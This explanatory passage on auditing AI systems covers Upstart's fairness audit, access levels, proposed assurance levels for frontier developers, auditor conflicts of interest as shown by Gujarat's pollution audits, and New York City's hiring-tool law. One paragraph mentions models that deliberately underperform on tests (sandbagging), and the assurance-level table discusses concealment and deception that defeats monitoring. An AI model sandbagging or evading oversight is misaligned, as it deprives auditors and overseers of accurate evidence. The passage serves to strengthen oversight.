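Relman Colfax gave findings and recommendations without an overall verdict. Lam and colleagues want every audit to end with a formal opinion and a public statement of which criteria the system met. Financial auditors have four standard opinions, including one for cases where they cannot reach a conclusion, and investors know what each means. AI auditors have no agreed equivalent, so a "pass" may mean different things from different firms.

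Follow-up was the strongest part of the contract. Upstart had to adopt the auditor's recommendations, and if it refused, the campaigners were free to sue for discrimination. It adopted nearly all of them, including the 90% threshold and better testing before every model update, but not the rule for deciding whether a fairer model is accurate enough.

Suppose the existing model scores 80 out of 100 for accuracy, but could plausibly score anywhere from 78 to 82 on new borrowers. An alternative scores 79 and turns down fewer Black applicants. Relman Colfax would accept the alternative because 79 is within the range Upstart already has to expect from its existing model. Upstart would compare the two models directly and reject the alternative if it was reliably one point worse. Upstart argued that its business depends on banks and investors who are very sensitive to accuracy.

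Relman Colfax conceded that a court might agree with Upstart. But developers build a model to perform as well as possible on their chosen measure, so almost any alternative will perform slightly worse on it. If no drop in performance is acceptable, lenders may search diligently for fairer models and never adopt one. Relman Colfax warned that such testing "could largely favor process over substantive change", which is close to Power's complaint about auditing in general.

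The audit changed how Upstart tests its models. Outsiders cannot tell whether it changed who gets a loan, because the contract kept the figures out of the public reports.

### Kinds of audit

Relman Colfax mainly carried out a technical audit, which measures what a system does. A governance and process audit examines how an organisation builds and runs the system, including who is responsible for addressing bias, whether that person can change the product, and whether they have done so.

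Technical audits and reviews of a company's risk assessment work better together. Lam and colleagues describe a hiring tool that lists candidates over several pages. Recruiters are much more likely to contact those on the first page, so a technical auditor who counts everyone on the list as "selected" could miss a bias in who appears there. Someone reading the company's risk assessment might notice the problem and tell the technical auditor to measure something else.

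Lam and colleagues combine both kinds in a "criterion audit", which they model on accounting. The auditor applies fixed, published criteria and reports whether the system meets each one. For hiring tools in New York City, they wrote 14 main criteria: eight on the statistical analysis, three on governance and three on the company's risk assessment. The company runs the tests and submits its records. The auditor then checks that the evidence is genuine, for instance by watching staff repeat a calculation or examining official messages.

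In the loan case, Upstart would have tested its own model under this approach, and Relman Colfax would have inspected the paperwork. This is cheaper, and Lam and colleagues argue that it also protects independence, because auditors who run the tests themselves end up judging their own work. They acknowledge the risk of rubber-stamping. They also all worked for BABL AI, which sells audits of this type. For a disputed system, having the auditor run the tests seems worth the extra money. If Upstart had searched for fairer models by its own standard, it might never have found the alternative that Relman Colfax did.

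### What each kind of access permits

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) includes a table comparing the kinds of access an auditor might have to a model. The table also includes documents and interviews.

| Access | What the auditor can do | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Queries alone ("black-box") | Submit chosen inputs and see the outputs, including for situations that have not yet arisen | Why the system behaves as it does, and what its developers intended |
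| Some internals ("grey-box") | See the probabilities behind an answer, or retrain the model on new examples to see how it changes | Most of the model's inner workings |
| Full internals ("white-box") | Inspect the model's parameters and internal calculations | How the company makes decisions about it |
| Training data and methods | Find missing groups, poor-quality data or a badly chosen goal | How the finished model behaves |
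| Documents and interviews | Learn who decided what, and compare policy with practice | Whether the documents and staff are truthful |

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should at least be able to query the finished model. Two models trained on the same data can differ greatly in accuracy and fairness, so reading about the training cannot replace testing the model itself. Cen and Alur compare querying a model to crash-testing a car, and having full access to crash-testing the car and then inspecting every part.

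Queries alone can still mislead an auditor. Upstart's model has no input for race, but real Black and white applicants may differ in the inputs it does use, which can lead to different approval rates. If an auditor could only submit pairs of invented applications that were identical except for race, the model would treat both applications in each pair alike, and the auditor might conclude that it was fair. Relman Colfax found the gap in approvals because it had data on real applicants.

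Queries may also reveal a harmful pattern without revealing its cause. Around 2017, Facebook began to give emoji reactions five times as much weight as "likes" when it ranked posts. Its own data scientists later found that posts drawing angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. The public learned of this from a whistleblower in 2021. Someone querying the system could have seen which posts rose to the top, but would have had to guess the weights. Cen and Alur suggest that an earlier audit of the training procedure might have made the company justify or abandon that weighting.

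Deeper access puts trade secrets and personal data at greater risk. An auditor can reduce this risk by working on the company's premises or on monitored computers, as accountants and lawyers do before a merger.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit report need to know how much access and effort its conclusion is based on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier developers. The paper's cost estimates are very rough.

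| Level | Time and cost | Main access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–600,000 | Queries to several versions of one system, with safeguards on and off; a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in safety measures | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
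| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Some model internals, samples of training records, internal safety documents, interviews across departments | Carelessness; favourable results that the company has picked out | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; secret training; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | The internals of every model, any process or decision, continuous monitoring | Most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
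| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident records, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, several separate audit teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

A high assurance level means that the audit's conclusion is reliable, not that the company is safe. An auditor could reach AAL-3 and conclude that a company's safeguards are poor.

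The scope also widens, from one system at AAL-1 to the whole company at AAL-3. Brundage and colleagues want this because an accurate audit of one product can still give a wrong picture of the company that made it. A company may have a well-protected public chatbot but also use a riskier internal version with fewer restrictions. It may also guard its public service carefully but leave the model's parameters easy to steal, and a thief could then run the model without any of the safeguards.

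Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They count one review by the evaluation group METR among the first AAL-1 audits, though they admit that work at this level would not qualify as an audit in some other fields. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to be achievable by mid-year.

They considered the top two levels out of reach for three reasons. The hardest to overcome is that an auditor has to be confident that nothing important is missing. An employee can switch off a safeguard in moments or carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. To rule out secret models, auditors would need to account for how the company used its computing power, which is technically difficult.

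Auditors also need monitoring that alerts them to important changes as they happen, so that confidence in their findings lasts. The information that would convince a sceptic is often what the company most needs to protect. Zero-knowledge proofs, a mathematical technique, could let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model, but they still need too much computing to be practical at scale. Researchers have also tried secure hardware that keeps the model secret from the evaluator and the tests secret from the company, but only with small models that were not in commercial use.

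Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if large investments began soon. Simpler methods could help in the meantime, such as stationing auditors permanently at the company, as US regulators already do at large banks and nuclear plants, and rewarding whistleblowers.

### A prototype that covers the whole process

Relman Colfax wrote its methods for one lender. If an auditor did this for every client, nobody could compare the results. Kim and colleagues designed a general procedure with four tools: a chart of who is responsible for what, a set of interview questions, a scoring table and a report template.

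The assessor begins by identifying the people in six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers, users, and the people the system affects. The assessor interviews them about every stage from idea to monitoring, and collects data, code, models and documents. Each topic then receives two scores, one for how the team worked and one for the results, on a scale from "lagging" to "industry-leading".

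The report ends with one of four grades. From highest to lowest, they mean that the system meets best practice, that it meets only baseline expectations, that it meets neither, or that the assessor did not get enough access to judge it. A company therefore cannot improve its grade by withholding evidence.

Kim and colleagues tried the procedure on two systems. The first was a tool for labelling business documents at a large private firm, where they interviewed four employees. They learned that the firm had built it under pressure from leaders who wanted to be seen doing something with AI. The firm had hardly consulted the intended users, and one interviewee described "building something that no one was asking for". The second system helped a public agency allocate housing assistance. They interviewed seven people there, including a user who complained that staff could not find out how the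 model affected people seeking help.

These findings support starting an audit early. A few conversations at the outset might have saved the firm from paying for an unwanted tool. By the time of the interviews, the housing system had passed through three teams, and people struggled to remember old decisions.

The pilots tested only part of the design. The researchers collected no data, performance results or documentation, so they could not test the scores for outcomes. They also did not interview anyone seeking housing. Six outside experts were mostly positive, but they had only seen a ten-minute presentation and had not used the procedure. One, a lawyer at a large car company, could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to third-party assurance. The interviews can uncover real problems, but there is no evidence yet that different assessors would give the same grade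 or that systems improve afterwards.

### How audits go wrong

Vague criteria can let two competent auditors reach opposite conclusions from the same data. New York City's rules for hiring tools require enough data for "statistically significant" results, but Cen and Alur point out that key parts of this requirement are unclear.

An audit's result can depend on whether the auditor presumes the model fair until proven otherwise or expects the company to prove fairness, a choice Cen and Alur compare to the burden of proof in court. For example, a model might approve 25 of 50 applicants from one group and 18 of 50 from another, a gap that could easily be chance by the usual standard. The first auditor will report no significant bias, while the second will fail the model because the same figures cannot rule out a gap of 30 percentage points.

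A test may also fail to measure what readers think it measures. Relman Colfax checked for proxies one input at a time, but machine-learning models combine inputs. Several facts about a person might together reveal their race when none of them does so alone. The firm acknowledged that its test could not detect such combinations, so its finding of no proxies is weaker than it first appears.

Tests of general-purpose models can also be unreliable because the developer may have trained the model on the test questions, or the model may deliberately perform badly (sandbagging). Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep their questions private, record in advance what they will measure and what would count as success, and check that the version they test is the one the public uses.

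Staged evidence is harder to deal with. BABL AI, an audit firm, admits in *Conducting third-party audits for automated employment decision tools* that companies can "lie, hide problems, or modify testing results in ways we can't detect". Auditors can make deception harder by choosing samples at random, comparing internal documents with public ones and giving employees a protected way to report problems. They can also count a refusal of access against the company if it has no good reason, as financial auditors do. But on the scale that Brundage and colleagues propose, auditors can expect to catch most deliberate concealment only at AAL-3, and below that level their conclusions still depend heavily on the company's honesty.

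### When findings expire

A sound audit finding may soon go out of date. Relman Colfax identified a fairer alternative to Upstart's model in 2022, but Upstart had updated the model before the analysis was complete, so there was little point in recommending the alternative as a replacement.

Brundage and colleagues propose that every audit conclusion come with validity conditions, which state what must stay the same for it to hold. For a loan model, the auditor might specify the model version, the score needed for approval and the kinds of people who apply. If the lender retrained the model or changed the required score, the conclusion would lapse until someone reviewed the change. The CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, similarly required Upstart to give notice of significant changes to its model before making them.

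Reviews should also be more frequent for things that change faster. Brundage and colleagues suggest examining governance once or twice a year, reviewing new releases and serious incidents as they occur, and using software to monitor a system's everyday behaviour. Accountants have established ideas about how large an error must be to affect an investor's decision, but AI auditors do not yet agree on how much a model must change before it needs another audit. If the threshold is too low, a company that updates its model every week will never finish being audited, but if it is too high, small changes can add up until the certificate no longer describes the system in use.

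Relman Colfax, Upstart's independent auditor, asked the company to apply the same tests to every future version of its model. This was a practical way to keep the audit useful after the next update. But the audit ended in March 2024, and Upstart has since been responsible for running the tests itself. To judge whether a fairer model is accurate enough, it uses the standard that Relman Colfax rejected.

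## Who pays, trains and checks the auditors

Companies nearly always pay their own auditors and usually choose them, so an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Upstart's critics reduced this risk by helping to choose its auditor.

Other AI companies have kept more control over their audits. HireVue, which sells software for assessing job candidates, hired the consultancy ORCAA to audit it. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that the audit covered the documents for only one of HireVue's assessments and did not independently evaluate its data or models. Anyone who wanted to read the result had to sign a confidentiality agreement. Raji and colleagues argue that when a company picks the auditor, sets the scope and faces few consequences, the audit may be no better than self-assessment.

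### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996 many polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit by a private firm, which visits three times and measures the pollution from the plant's chimneys and drains. As safeguards, the state required audit teams to have relevant degrees and a certificate renewed every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years running, and allowed the regulator to strike off anyone who filed false reports.

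But the plants chose and paid the auditors, and hardly anyone checked the results. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test another arrangement. They took all 473 plants in two industrial regions that needed this kind of audit and chose about half at random for a new system, which ran for two years. The rest carried on as before. The new system differed in four ways:

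- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a modest profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings came closer to the repeat readings earned more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

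Near the end, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system to find out how honestly auditors ordinarily reported. For particles from boiler chimneys, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit and placed 73% in a narrow band just below it. In the repeat readings, 59% of the plants were over the limit and only 19% were in that band. Auditors had apparently been inventing figures that were low enough to pass but not so low as to attract attention.

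Across all the pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut false passes by about 80%, to roughly one reading in 20. Some firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants they were assigned than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement did not come from attracting more honest auditors.

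About six months after the last audit visits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower among plants in the new system than among those in the old (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the researchers' own network, reports a 28% fall. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The average depends heavily on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group. Capping the top 1% of readings cuts the estimate almost in half, though Duflo and colleagues had good reasons to believe those readings.

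The improvement came almost entirely from the worst polluters, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Honest audits probably mattered most to these plants because they were the most likely to face serious penalties. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant at up to one and a half times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the electricity in fewer than 10% of cases. Above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70%.

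Duflo and colleagues estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and tentatively valued the benefits at $7,300. The regulator approved the changes in 2012 and introduced them in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study. Software now assigns the auditors. In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules that also call for random assignment. The rules forbid auditors to check their own earlier work and provide for an agency to certify, monitor and discipline auditors. They leave fees to later guidelines, so it is unclear whether plants elsewhere will stop paying their auditors directly.

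### How much of this applies to AI

AI auditors face the same conflict of interest. The old system in Gujarat shows that certificates, rotation and the threat of expulsion may achieve little while the client still chooses and pays the auditor. The low fees there are also a warning for AI audits, because an auditor who charges less than the required tests cost has probably skipped some of them.

Repeat checks might work better for AI than for pollution. A factory's emissions change from day to day, so two honest auditors can get different readings. But a company can keep an exact copy of a model and its test data, so a second auditor can run the same test on the same version.

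But Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and a standard way to measure it. AI auditors often have neither, so an accuracy bonus would be hard to run fairly until someone settled the criteria.

Random assignment also works best when many auditors can do the same job. A city could find several firms able to calculate selection rates for a hiring tool, but few firms can examine the most capable models. An auditor needs time to understand a complicated system, and much of that effort is wasted if a different firm takes over every year. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer periods in such cases.

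The experiment also does not show which of the four changes produced the results, because the researchers tested them as a package. Reported pollution in the new system jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but the researchers had not introduced it at random. They doubt that higher pay alone would have helped, because auditors could have kept the extra money and continued to invent figures. A government that copied only the cheapest part of the reform might see no improvement.

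### A certificate for breast implants

A certifier can fail without fabricating anything. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made breast implants for hundreds of thousands of women worldwide. To sell them in the EU, it needed approval from a notified body, a private organisation that a government authorises to check products. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier, which approved its quality system and made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance.

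For years PIP filled many of its implants with cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use, and hid the evidence when the certifier came. French health inspectors uncovered the fraud in 2010, after reports that the implants were rupturing unusually often. A court later sent the company's founder to prison.

A German woman who sued TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have revealed the fraud. TÜV Rheinland maintained that PIP had deceived it too. In 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, test the implants or read business records, although it had to act if it had evidence of a problem. EU law now requires surprise visits to makers of such devices at least once every five years.

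The breast implant maker PIP paid its certifier, TÜV Rheinland, but the main problem was that TÜV Rheinland mostly examined how PIP said it made implants. Paying the certifier from a central fund would not have solved this, and a government inspector who did the same checks would probably also have missed the unapproved silicone. An AI auditor who reads a company's testing policy but never tests the model could miss faults in much the same way.

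### Fees, cooling-off periods and rotation

Raji and colleagues favour having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund. Besides Gujarat, they cite vehicle testing, where car owners who can choose their inspector tend to pick a lenient one and are less likely to return to a garage that failed them.

Whoever runs such a scheme has to set the fee. If it is too low, auditors will be less thorough, and if it is too high, small companies will struggle to pay their share. The administrator also has to choose auditors who know the type of system being audited, since an expert in credit scoring may not be qualified to examine a medical scanner. One compromise is to draw at random from a shortlist of qualified firms. Another is to have the company and its critics agree on an auditor, as Upstart did, but that requires critics with enough influence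 to make the company negotiate.

Auditors may also be lenient with a company because they hope to sell it other services. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned both audit and consulting fees from Enron, the American energy company that overstated its profits by $1.5 billion before it collapsed in 2001. Vehicle-testing garages with more services to sell have also been more likely to pass cars that broke emissions limits. But one study found that the hope of further work did not affect the reports that independent experts wrote for takeover targets.

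A cooling-off period bars an auditor from selling a company other services for a fixed time before and after the audit. This restriction is a bigger problem in AI than in accounting, because many of the people who understand AI systems well enough to audit them earn their living by building them or advising their makers. A strict rule would exclude some of the best candidates from an already small field.

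Rotating auditors keeps them from becoming too familiar with the organisations they audit. An analysis of nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers found that auditors were more lenient at sites they had inspected before. But auditors also learn where to look, and a newcomer has to start again. As a compromise, US law requires listed companies to change the partner in charge of the audit, though not the firm. One study of this rule found few benefits overall, but companies corrected more of their past accounts in the first two years after a change, so a new partner may catch some errors. For AI, replacing the lead auditor every few years and keeping the rest of the team seems a sensible starting point.

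### An overseer for AI auditors

After Enron, Congress created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to register, inspect and discipline the firms that audit listed companies. Raji and colleagues cite evidence that auditors subject to its inspections do better work than those it was not allowed to inspect, most of which were abroad. The inspections also drove some weaker firms out of the market. The board keeps any faults it finds in a firm's quality controls private if the firm fixes them within 12 months, which gives the firm a strong reason to do so.

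Raji and colleagues propose a similar board for AI. It could set rules on auditors' independence, decide whether auditors must rotate, stop them selling other services to their clients and punish those who break its standards. It might also vet outsiders who want access to a company's systems. A public database would hold at least a summary of every audit, so a company could not use a confidentiality agreement to hide a bad one. But one study put the average cost of meeting the reporting rules in the law that created the PCAOB at $2.2 million per listed company, far more than most start-ups could afford.

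A larger difficulty is that AI auditing largely lacks detailed standards like those the PCAOB inspects auditors against. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022) reports a survey of 152 people working in or around the field, 56 of whom had taken part in an audit. Only 7% of the practitioners used a standard framework and set of tools. When the researchers asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process, only seven supplied any documentation, and four supplied results.

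The auditors also had little power. Four in five had recommended changes that nobody made, and 65% could not get a commitment from the company to fix problems by a set date. They ranked cost and companies' unwillingness to be audited as their two biggest obstacles. Several interviewees said companies preferred not to look, because finding discrimination might make them legally liable for it. Most respondents were American and the survey is more than four years old, so the exact percentages may no longer hold.

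When respondents ranked 13 possible regulations, they put compulsory audits first and accreditation of auditors among the bottom three. Raji and colleagues, by contrast, find strong support in other fields for training, standards and accreditation. The evidence on training is persuasive. Food inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply the health code, and a randomised trial found that training and peer review made them more accurate and consistent. The evidence on government licences is much weaker. Several studies of accountants, for example, found that changing licensing requirements made no meaningful difference to quality.

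Respondents could rank accreditation low without opposing it, though auditors do have an interest in avoiding new requirements. They may also have been right to put other measures first. Cathy O'Neil, who runs ORCAA, feared that laws would define audits too narrowly. If accreditation began before people agreed on what makes a good audit, accreditors would have to judge auditors mainly on their paperwork.

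### Protecting people nobody hired

Journalists, campaigners and academics have exposed many of the best-known faults in AI systems without a contract or the company's permission. They avoid the conflict of interest that fees create, but they face legal risks. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to researchers at New York University who were studying how it delivers advertisements. The German group AlgorithmWatch said Instagram had threatened it with legal action. The facial recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed organisations that had investigated it.

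In the United States the main worry has been an anti-hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which companies could use against people who break a website's terms by collecting data. A federal court ruled in 2020 that research into algorithmic discrimination does not violate the act, but a journalist interviewed for *Who Audits the Auditors?* said the legal threat was still a concern in this work.

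Raji and colleagues suggest that professional standards could define when an outside auditor is protected from liability. Auditors who sold a company's secrets or mishandled personal data would lose their credentials. Some such condition is necessary because companies have a legitimate concern about privacy. The political consultancy Cambridge Analytica, for example, obtained data on millions of Facebook users through an app built by a university researcher. Raji and colleagues also want protection to extend beyond academics to journalists, law firms and public-interest groups, because academics tend to study what is new to their field, which may not be what the people affected most need to know.

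The EU has gone further than the United States. Under its Digital Services Act, the largest online platforms must let qualifying researchers use data that is already public. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers this access.

### Europe's audits of the largest platforms

The Digital Services Act also put several of these remedies into law. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, whose algorithms decide what those users see, to pay for an independent audit every year. In the 12 months before the audit, the auditor cannot have sold the company other services connected with the matters being audited, and it must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. The fee cannot depend on the result, and no firm can audit the same company for more than ten years in a row.

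These rules guard more firmly against auditors selling other services to their clients than against auditors growing too close to them, since ten years is a long time to work with one client. They do not address the central conflict of interest. Raji and colleagues observed that the original proposal called auditors independent even though the platform would choose and pay them.

The first reports appeared in late 2024. Google and Meta both chose EY, TikTok chose KPMG, and X chose FTI Consulting, so the work went largely to big accounting and consulting firms. The auditors gave several platforms negative conclusions on particular duties, which counts against the simple theory that paid auditors always please their clients.

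The passes and failures in these reports are hard to interpret. A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform with one minor fault gets the same overall opinion as one with many serious faults. Auditors also declined to reach a conclusion on some duties that the Commission was already investigating, often the ones outsiders cared about most. Before the audit begins, the platform gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor may reject them, but has few alternatives when a duty is as vague as reducing "systemic risks". The Swedish benefits agency had similar freedom when it designed its own fairness test.

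### Standards for companies and their certifiers

International standards bodies have begun to fill part of the gap. ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews through which an organisation controls its use of AI. A company can hire a certifier to confirm that it meets the standard.

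A certificate of this kind describes the organisation, not its products. A company could hold one and still sell a hiring tool that works badly for older applicants, provided it had followed suitable procedures for finding and managing such problems. The certificate is evidence that somebody is responsible for the issue, but a buyer who wants to know how the tool performs still needs test results.

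ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, sets out what certifiers' auditors need to know and how they should carry out certification to ISO/IEC 42001. A national accreditation body can then check certifiers against the standard, which makes it harder for unqualified firms to sell certificates. However, the company being certified still chooses and pays its certifier, and the certifier pays for its own accreditation.

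### Britain's attempt to build a profession

In its 2025 roadmap the UK government considered three ways to improve the quality of AI assurance.

| Model | Who or what gets approved | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Professional certification or registration | An individual practitioner | It needs training and qualifications that are still patchy |
| Process certification | A method, such as a way to test for bias | It is slow and expensive, and may fix a method in place while experts still disagree about it |
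| Accreditation | A firm | Few suitable standards exist, although the national accreditation service was running a pilot for certifiers using ISO/IEC 42001 |

The government chose to begin with individuals and suggested certifying auditors first. It planned a consortium to write a voluntary code of ethics, a framework of the skills practitioners need, and a list of the information that different kinds of assurance require. It also promised an £11 million innovation fund for new ways of assessing highly capable systems.

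Auditors need better training. Research with the Alan Turing Institute found that they have to judge a system's wider effects on society as well as its technical compliance, but that there was no obvious route into the job and firms mostly trained their own staff. The roadmap also cites a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm.

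The government also estimated that the industry employed about 12,500 people and could be worth £18.8 billion a year by 2035, up from about £1 billion, if Britain removes barriers to the wider use of AI. That forecast deserves caution because even the market's present size is uncertain. The roadmap gives a count of 524 companies in one place and 161 UK-based assurance firms in another, and describes third-party providers as a relatively small part of the total.

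Progress has been slow. The consortium, chaired by BCS, the professional body for IT, started work only in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap. techUK, the trade association that leads the consortium's industry group, describes the launch in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step* (2026). techUK's *One year on* reports that the code, the skills framework and the information list were all still under way in late September. By then the National Physical Laboratory had begun leading a new Centre for AI Measurement, which is meant to make test results easier to compare. The innovation fund was due to take its first applications in spring 2026, but techUK was still planning a discussion of what the fund should support "as it opens for applications".

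According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the consortium is supposed to build the "credibility and status" of AI assurance services as well as write the code. A body that promotes an industry may hesitate to publicise the industry's failures, which is one reason to have a different body discipline auditors.

In *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models*, the accountants' body ICAEW welcomed the roadmap's attention to independence, competence and ethics, and noted that its own code rests on similar principles. A code can define misconduct and give an honest auditor grounds to refuse a client's request. But none of the three British models changes who selects and pays the auditor. The auditors who invented pollution readings in Gujarat also already had degrees and certificates.

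## New York City's bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 was the first law in the world to make bias audits compulsory for commercial software. Since July 2023 it has required yearly audits of certain software that employers use to sort job applicants and staff seeking promotion, but few employers have published one. The city neither trains auditors nor keeps a list of approved ones, whereas Britain set out to build a profession of AI auditors without requiring anyone to hire them.

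### What the law requires

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* covers software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, category, ranking or recommendation, and that "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement about whom to hire or promote. In its rules, the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, defines "substantially" to mean that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other evidence, including a person's judgement. The law covers early screening as well as final decisions, but not searches for people who have not applied.

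An employer that uses such a tool for a job based in New York has three duties:

- **Audit:** In the year before the employer uses the tool, an independent auditor must have calculated how people of each sex, race and ethnicity fare, and each combination of these.
- **Publication:** The employer must post a summary on its careers page with the results, the source of the data, the number of people in each group, the number whose group is unknown, and the date it began using the tool.
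- **Notice:** At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell candidates who live in the city about it and about the qualities it assesses. A general notice on the website is enough. It must explain how to ask for another selection process, but the employer need not provide one.

A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones cost $500 to $1,500. Each day of unlawful use is a separate violation.

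The auditor must not have helped build, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a significant financial interest in either. But the employer or vendor picks the auditor, which creates the same conflict of interest that corrupted Gujarat's pollution audits. The required audit also does not have to test for bias by age or disability, two common grounds for discrimination in hiring.

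### How the impact ratio works

The main figure in each audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 120 of 300 women. The rates are 50% and 40%, so the women's impact ratio is 40 divided by 50, or 0.80.

That only just meets US regulators' 80% rule of thumb for spotting possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no threshold, and the city's guidance confirms that the law requires no action when an audit finds a disparity. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.40, keep using the tool and still comply with Local Law 144. The employer might be breaking federal, state or city discrimination law, but the department does not enforce those laws and refers discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

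When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may have little to do with who gets the job. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.00. If the employer then interviews only the top 20, and 15 of them are men, the women's selection rate is a third of the men's, but the published audit would not show this.

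### Why the same tool can get different ratios

With small groups, one person can change the result. In an example from the city's own rules, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.789. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, as these women do, but must still report the group's size and selection rate. This avoids misleading figures, but it means that audits can provide the least information about the smallest minorities.

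Many applicants do not state their race or sex. Suppose another 100 people had applied in the first example without giving their sex. If all of them were women and the tool had rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 120 out of 400, and the ratio would fall from 0.80 to 0.60. If the tool had selected them all, women would have done better than men. The published ratio would be 0.80 in both of these extreme cases, because it leaves out applicants whose sex is unknown. The city does not let auditors estimate people's race or sex, as Upstart's auditor did.

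Auditors may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool, even if they hire for different kinds of job. An employer can rely on the pooled audit if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool before. Two employers could together produce the figures in the first example:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.40 |
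| Employer B | 150 of 300 | 100 of 200 | 1.00 |
| Pooled | 200 of 400 | 120 of 300 | 0.80 |

Both could publish 0.80. A woman applying to employer A would have no way of learning that its own ratio was half that.

### What researchers found

For *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023. They looked for the required documents as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. In the final count, 18 employers had an audit report (5%) and 13 had a notice to candidates (3%). Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had an audit report and 12 had a notice.

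The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates or offer many internships, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. It also included employers that the researchers already knew had published audits, which may have raised the count. But the students could miss documents, and when the researchers emailed employers, two replied with audits that nobody had found.

The 95% of employers without a posted audit did not necessarily break the law. An employer may have posted no audit because it uses no such tool, because it decided that its tool falls outside the definition, or because it is hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

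*Auditing Work* (Groves, Metcalf and colleagues, 2024) examines the law from the auditors' perspective, drawing on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners. It concludes that the law failed to create an effective system of auditing. *Code & conduct* (Groves, 2024), a companion report for policymakers, describes auditors who struggled to get the data they needed and had no agreed standards for their role. One interviewee blamed "quite heavy" lobbying by large employment companies for narrowing the law's scope. Auditors also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the 0.80 line, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it.

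The published results looked much better than that. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.80. This is consistent with employers withholding bad audits, but the evidence is indirect. It relies partly on auditors' recollections of their clients rather than a count, and employers with fairer tools may be more willing to have them audited.

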